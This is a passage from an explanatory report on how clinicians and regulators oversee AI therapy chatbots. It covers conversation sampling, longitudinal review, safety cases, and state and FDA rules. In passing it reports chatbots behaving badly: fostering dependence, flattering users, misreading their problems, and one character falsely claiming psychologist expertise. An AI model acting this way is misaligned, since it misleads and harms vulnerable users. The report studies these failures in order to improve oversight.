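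They also found that reviewers were less likely to criticise a flagged conversation if the live alarm had already interrupted it. They conclude that the alarm had often turned the conversation towards what the client needed. But the automated evaluator may give interrupted conversations low scores because they end abruptly, or reviewers may be more lenient once they know the software has intervened. These explanations would lead to different changes. If abrupt endings lower the scores, for example, the evaluator might need adjusting.

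Random samples are particularly important for catching misreadings, because automated scores may not measure them. The company's examples show ratings for eight qualities, including empathy, safety and sycophancy, but not for whether the coach correctly understood the client's problem. In one example, a simulated student says her courses are demanding, and the coach asks whether she struggles more with the workload or with anxiety about her performance, which is almost exactly the question Ines needed. The conversation scored "good" on everything, but the evaluator's comments don't mention the question. A coach that had guessed instead of asking might have scored just as well, even with a wrong guess if the student had gone along with it.

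The company could add a rating for whether the client confirmed the problem before the coach began working on it. It could also ask users at the end, "Did we talk about what was bothering you?" and flag any conversation where the answer is no. Ines might still say yes, but others would say no, and clinicians could learn from some of the misreadings this reveals.

Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, one advises it, and another is working with it on research. Their account helpfully describes how clinicians found particular faults and what the company changed, but it is much weaker evidence of how many faults remain.

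### Following one person over time

So far, the unit of review has been a reply or a conversation. Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, argue that oversight should also follow a person across sessions, as supervision does in human therapy. They fear that a chatbot may slowly make someone more dependent on it, or help them avoid what frightens them, without writing a message that a filter would block.

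They base this on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer can argue that its system is incapable of harm, that outside controls prevent harm, or that people can trust the system even though it could do harm. A therapy chatbot can write harmful replies, which rules out the first argument. Williams and colleagues think the second is insufficient because filters catch individual messages, while some harms build up over many sessions. Developers would have to show why people should trust the system, with evidence about the values they chose, how they trained the model on them, and how they watch for problems after launch. They call a convincing case of this kind "alignment plausibility".

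The second step is weak because a control that followed users over time might catch the gradual harm that filters judging single messages will miss. The paper recommends something close to this. The case for longer-term oversight holds either way, because trust in the system and outside control both require someone to notice when a person is getting worse. Nobody has yet shown that this kind of oversight helps clients. Williams and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional product and acknowledge that good measures for alignment are still lacking.

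Some behaviour in the Therabot trial is hard to judge from one conversation. Users gave the chatbot nicknames, messaged it throughout the day "just to check in", and in several cases told it they loved it. Jacobson considers such a bond an asset as long as the chatbot keeps appropriate boundaries. Heinz acknowledges that people may become attached, and thinks some users were disappointed when the trial ended. A message to check in is harmless, but a clinician would want to know if someone sends ten a day and has stopped seeing friends, and would have to read several weeks of conversations to find out.

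The same is true of Ines. She leaves her first session persuaded that her work is good enough, and feels better. A week later she is stressed again and has much the same conversation. Each session might pass review as kind and competent. By the fourth week, someone reading them in order would probably wonder why she never mentions what she has written.

Random samples of conversations would almost never reveal this. Suppose she has 12 conversations and clinicians read 1% of all conversations, chosen at random. The chance that they read at least two of hers is:

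1 − 0.99^12 − 12 × 0.01 × 0.99^11 = 0.6%

If the service instead chose 1% of its users and read all their conversations, it would read the same amount on average but see each chosen user's whole history. But the sample would include fewer people, a few frequent users could take up much of the reviewers' time, and the estimate of how common a fault is would be less precise. A service could do both, using a sample of conversations to estimate error rates and a smaller sample of users to look for gradual changes.

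A client's own therapist may be the best person to review their conversations. Therapists at Grow Therapy can read their clients' conversations with the coach and can turn it off for one client or all of them. More than half of the company's 25,000-plus clinicians have at least one client who uses it. Ines's therapist might already know that she hasn't started the essay, and would quickly recognise the mistake. But Scult and colleagues don't report how often therapists read these conversations, and a therapist with 30 clients may have little time to do so.

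Therapists can also ask patients whether they use chatbots. Dominic Candido, a psychologist who is not involved with Therabot, told Valley News that he wants patients who use these tools to let him know, because "we might be working at cross purposes." If a therapist is encouraging Ines to write a bad first page while a chatbot tells her to rest, neither has access to the other's advice unless she shares it.

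Following someone over time reduces their privacy. A reviewer who reads three months of a person's anonymous transcripts may be able to work out who they are, which is harder to do from a single conversation. Users may also tell the chatbot less if they know their therapist will read it, and in RAND's survey most of the young people who used chatbots for support had told nobody about it. Users should at least know who can read their conversations and be able to choose whether a therapist sees them. People who use a general chatbot on their own usually have no therapist to share the conversations with.

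### Testing one form of review against another

The studies in this section do not show which form of review works best. The Therabot trial had no unsupervised group, and Grow Therapy had no group with a different kind of review. Leung and colleagues reviewed research on general-purpose models and found ten studies of treatment support. The comparisons they list include CBT therapists, primary care doctors and trainee psychotherapists, but not different forms of oversight.

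In a direct test, all users would have the same chatbot and the same crisis monitoring. Researchers could randomly assign half of them to have a clinician approve the formulation before the first exercise, while the other half had only the usual review of flagged conversations. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know the group assignments would ask each user what had been troubling them. Clinicians could then compare the answers with what the chatbot had worked on.

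Suppose 30% of users in the second group spent the session on the wrong problem, and the researchers hoped approval would reduce this to 20%. They would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is 580 people, nearly three times as many as in the Therabot trial. The researchers should also record how long clinicians spent on each check and how many users left while waiting.

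## What laws and professional rules require of clinicians

In the United States, the rules for clinicians who work with chatbots come mainly from the states, because states license therapists. In 2025, Illinois and Nevada passed laws meant to keep AI out of therapeutic conversations, while Utah passed one that allows it under certain conditions.

### Illinois, Nevada and Utah

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public and prohibits them from letting AI communicate therapeutically with clients. Therapeutic communication includes reassuring someone or reflecting their thoughts when done "in a clinical or professional setting". Professionals can still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping therapy notes. If the software records or transcribes a session, the client must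 first agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. AI may also draft a treatment plan, but the professional must review and approve it.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is stricter. A company may not claim that its AI system can provide professional mental health care, or offer a system specifically programmed to provide what would count as such care if a person provided it. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor, psychologist or social worker. Clinicians may use AI only for administrative tasks such as billing and organising session notes. NASW Nevada, the state's association of social workers, advises members in *AI regulation in Nevada* that AI tools can still assist them with therapy and diagnosis. This advice is hard to reconcile with the text of the law, and clinicians would be unwise to rely on it.

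The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) allows mental health chatbots. The supplier must make clear that the chatbot is AI before the user's first conversation, after any gap of more than a week, and whenever the user asks. The supplier may not sell what users type or use it to choose advertisements.

Utah also gives suppliers a legal defence if they file a written policy with the state and follow it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development and review, how the supplier responds in real time to acute danger, and how regular tests ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. The testing standard is demanding. The Therabot trial, for example, could not have met it because it had no comparison group assigned to human therapists.

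| | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that talks to clients | Banned as therapy | Banned as professional care | Allowed, with disclosure |
| Clinicians' own use of AI | Administration, records, draft plans | Administration only | No specific limits in this law |
| What a clinician must review | Treatment plans and recommendations that AI drafts | Accuracy of AI-generated billing and session-note material | No fixed duty, but the defence requires therapists' involvement |
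| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation | $15,000 per violation for companies, professional discipline for clinicians | $2,500 per violation, $5,000 for breaching an order |

### What other states did in 2026

Five more states passed laws in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). The laws in Colorado, Maine, Tennessee and Vermont are already in force, and Rhode Island's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Tennessee's is the narrowest and only bars companies from presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional. Maine and Colorado let AI propose treatment plans if a clinician reviews and approves them, but Rhode Island prohibits this with limited exceptions, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026).

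People already read Colorado's law differently. Becker's Behavioral Health describes it as a ban on AI therapy chatbots. The National Law Review says that companies can still offer a chatbot but can't call it a therapist. Gretchen Rydin, a Colorado legislator who supported the law, told Digital Health Insights that it stops AI from providing therapy independently. A developer would need legal advice before relying on any of these descriptions.

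California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, by 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. The bill would have required licensed professionals to approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and triage decisions, and barred AI from conducting psychotherapy unless federal regulators had cleared it, according to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026). Newsom thought the bill was too broad, partly because clinicians would have had to approve routine screening decisions directly. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, plans to reintroduce it.

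Newsom signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Clinics and physicians will have to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional exercises independent judgement whenever AI informs a patient's care. The law also prohibits them from letting AI independently perform clinical functions reserved for licensed professionals.

California has separate rules for companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and company. SB 243 requires companies to identify users who show signs of suicidal thoughts and bars chatbots from posing as health professionals, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom vetoes AI child protection bill amid tech industry opposition* (2025). SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026, requires companies to notify parents in certain cases when a child threatens self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills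 that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). New York's companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025, requires a protocol for suicidal users and regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a person. These rules cover danger and disclosure, so they wouldn't help Ines, the imaginary student who can't start her essay, if a chatbot treated her as a perfectionist.

Congress could still override some of these state laws. In March 2026 the White House urged it to broadly override state AI laws, according to National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026).

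### The Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines digital mental health devices as products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2025). The discussion therefore largely left out the general chatbots that many people use for support.

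At the meeting, the FDA warned that a device might miss suicidal thoughts, misidentify symptoms or encourage an unhealthy attachment. According to ICT&Health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025), committee members were also concerned about how easily AI output influences people and how long-term use might affect them. They discussed what clinical evidence manufacturers should provide and how they should monitor products that change after launch.

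The FDA has still not approved a generative AI therapist. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, checked the FDA's list of 1,614 authorised AI-enabled devices on 29 September 2026 and found no generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen's page belongs to an app company, so it is a weaker source than the FDA.

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices. The agency suggests judging risk by how serious the clinical consequences could be and how independently the device acts. Before approval, a manufacturer might have to show the device's competence in benchmark tests and then confirm it clinically. The FDA (2026) says it modelled this approach loosely on how physicians train. It invited comments until 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical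 Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor policy.

Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering how to assess risk across realistic conversations. This could help catch misreadings, since a kind reply about perfectionism might pass on its own but fail once assessors saw that Ines had written nothing. According to the paper, changing the prompt can also change the device. A team that revises its prompt every two weeks would need to know which revisions require new evidence, but the FDA has not yet settled this.

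### Prescribed and over-the-counter tools

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* distinguishes two ways of using a model as therapy. In the first, a licensed clinician prescribes it, monitors whether it works and deals with any harm. In the second, people use it without a clinician, as they would an over-the-counter medicine, and regulators would mainly check whether the maker's claims were valid. The Academy notes that some tools are already used in this second way, although nobody has formally approved or rigorously tested them.

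Prescribing a chatbot would involve more than recommending an app. Nicholas Jacobson, one of Therabot's developers, writes that the chatbot and the therapist need to share the same approach and aims. He compares this to coordination between separate providers, which he says most therapists won't do.

Experts who responded to the Academy disagreed about whether a person must always be involved. The psychiatrist and anthropologist Arthur Kleinman thinks so, because no one has shown that AI can evaluate its own work without bias. Jacobson agrees for now but would relax oversight as evidence of safety grows. Hank Greely, a law professor, would drop the requirement wherever developers proved that AI worked at least as well without it. Daniel Barron would decide task by task, with more supervision for a diagnosis than for standard advice about sleep. Outside experts could evaluate the results of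 an automated service, which would meet Kleinman's objection without requiring a clinician in every conversation.

Alison Darcy, the founder of Woebot, writes in the same publication that the American Psychological Association, the American Psychiatric Association and others want more clinical oversight of chatbots and a human in the loop. The American Psychological Association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* gives clinicians guidance on talking with patients about chatbots. Such guidance isn't law, but a court or licensing board may consider it when deciding what a reasonable clinician would have done.

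### Does reading a sample count as review?

Whether clinicians can review only a sample of AI output depends on what the law requires them to review. Illinois requires "review and approval" of treatment plans and recommendations. A clinician can't approve a plan that nobody has read, so sampling wouldn't be enough. Nevada requires clinicians to independently check the accuracy of "any report, data or other information" that AI generates for billing or session notes, which also seems to rule out sampling. Neither state requires clinicians to review therapy conversations between AI and clients, because both ban clinicians from using AI in that way.

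In Utah, a supplier could include sampled review in the policy it files. The policy must reasonably ensure "regular, objective reviews" of safety, accuracy and efficacy, which may include audits. The supplier could probably combine random samples with reviews of flagged conversations, as Grow Therapy does, but it would also need to meet the other conditions, including the tests of risk.

None of the three laws sets a minimum time for review or requires the clinician to ask what the client meant. A therapist might approve 40 plans in an hour, miss several misreadings, and still formally comply. Nevada's word "independently" helps because it suggests that the clinician should compare an AI summary with their own record of the session, not just check that the summary sounds plausible.

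The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations using certain high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These systems include AI in medical devices that need outside certification. The systems must let those people override an output and help them stay aware of automation bias. The Act doesn't specify how many therapy conversations a reviewer must read, and these duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

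Illinois may also restrict the use of AI to monitor for suicidal thoughts, one of the main safeguards. The state prohibits licensed professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", even if a clinician reviews the output, and this monitoring arguably does that. California requires some chatbot companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, so a safety feature required there could create a legal problem for a clinician in Illinois.

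### Who is liable for an approved misreading?

Suppose software drafts a treatment plan from a transcript of one of Ines's sessions. The plan describes her as a perfectionist and recommends that she stop working at six. Her therapist approves it without checking whether she has started the essay, and she avoids the essay for another month.

In Illinois, a professional who uses AI for permitted tasks keeps "full responsibility" for its output, so the therapist couldn't simply blame the software. To win damages in an ordinary negligence claim, Ines would still usually have to show that a reasonable therapist would have noticed the mistake and that the approval caused her harm. A bad month with an essay might not be enough, but a person whose plan missed signs of abuse could have a much stronger claim.

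The developer might also be liable if its software was defective, but could argue that the therapist should have stopped the bad plan. California's AB 2575 would have blocked one version of this argument, that the clinician's failure to override the output broke the chain of responsibility. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because of its evidence standard and the labour commissioner's lack of medical expertise. An earlier California law, AB 316, prevents developers from escaping liability by claiming that their AI acted autonomously. That helps an injured client, but it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between a developer and a clinician.

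Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) found that no state had passed a law in 2026, by the time of publication, on liability for harm from AI tools. Utah's defence applies only to alleged breaches of its licensing law, so a supplier couldn't use it to defeat an ordinary negligence claim.

A clinician's signature can give a company some legal protection while doing little to protect the client clinically. Clinicians who agree to review AI output should ask for enough time and information to reject it. The service should record what each clinician saw, what they changed and why, because "approved" alone won't show whether anyone looked for a misreading.

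### The wellness label

A company can avoid some of these rules by describing its product as coaching, self-help or wellness. Illinois exempts publicly available self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy, and Nevada has a similar exemption. The FDA's definition depends on whether the maker intends the product to treat or diagnose a psychiatric condition. "Practise calming techniques" is therefore a safer claim than "treat your anxiety", even if the conversations are much the same.

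Whether a state's law covers a chatbot can depend on more than its label. Nevada also considers what the company programmed the system to do. Utah's definition depends on whether a reasonable person would believe that the chatbot can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. A product marketed as a "guide" could meet that definition if it takes users through cognitive restructuring for panic attacks.

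Clinical involvement can increase legal risk. In Illinois, a chatbot that a therapist offers between sessions looks more like communication in a professional setting than a stand-alone wellness app does. A company might respond by removing the therapist, which could make the product easier to sell there but less safe. A better rule would consider what the product does and what users reasonably expect from it, as Utah's definition partly does.

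### Strict rules and unsupervised chatbots

Supporters of strict rules argue that people in distress can't easily judge whether an AI therapist is competent. Jefferson Public Radio's *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) describes a chatbot character called "Psychologist" that claims expertise in empathy, while a disclaimer in smaller type tells users to treat everything it writes as fiction. A ban on such claims seems easy to justify. Le Ondra Clark Harvey, who heads the California Behavioral Health Association, warned lawmakers that chatbots can also mishandle crises. Supporters of SB 903 wanted to protect professionals' jobs as well as users' safety.

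Opponents worry that such laws will limit access to care. Robert Boykin of TechNet, which represents technology companies, called SB 903 a "clinician bottleneck" in a state where every county is short of behavioural health workers. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada may deny people a safe and effective treatment. That overstates the evidence, because Therabot's promising results came while staff were checking its replies.

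A more persuasive objection is that these laws can remove a carefully designed chatbot while leaving general ones available. If Nevada stops a company from offering a chatbot designed with clinicians, someone who can't find a therapist can still open ChatGPT. How often people do this is an open question. Researchers could compare Illinois with neighbouring states before and after its ban, and ask people where they sought help, whether they also saw a therapist, and whether they gave up looking.

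Lawmakers have options between a ban and no rules. They could allow a chatbot built for mental health support if its maker showed regular clinical review, and require crisis protocols from general chatbots however their makers describe them. This would leave fewer people with only an unsupervised product, but the state would still have to check that the promised review was not just a formality.
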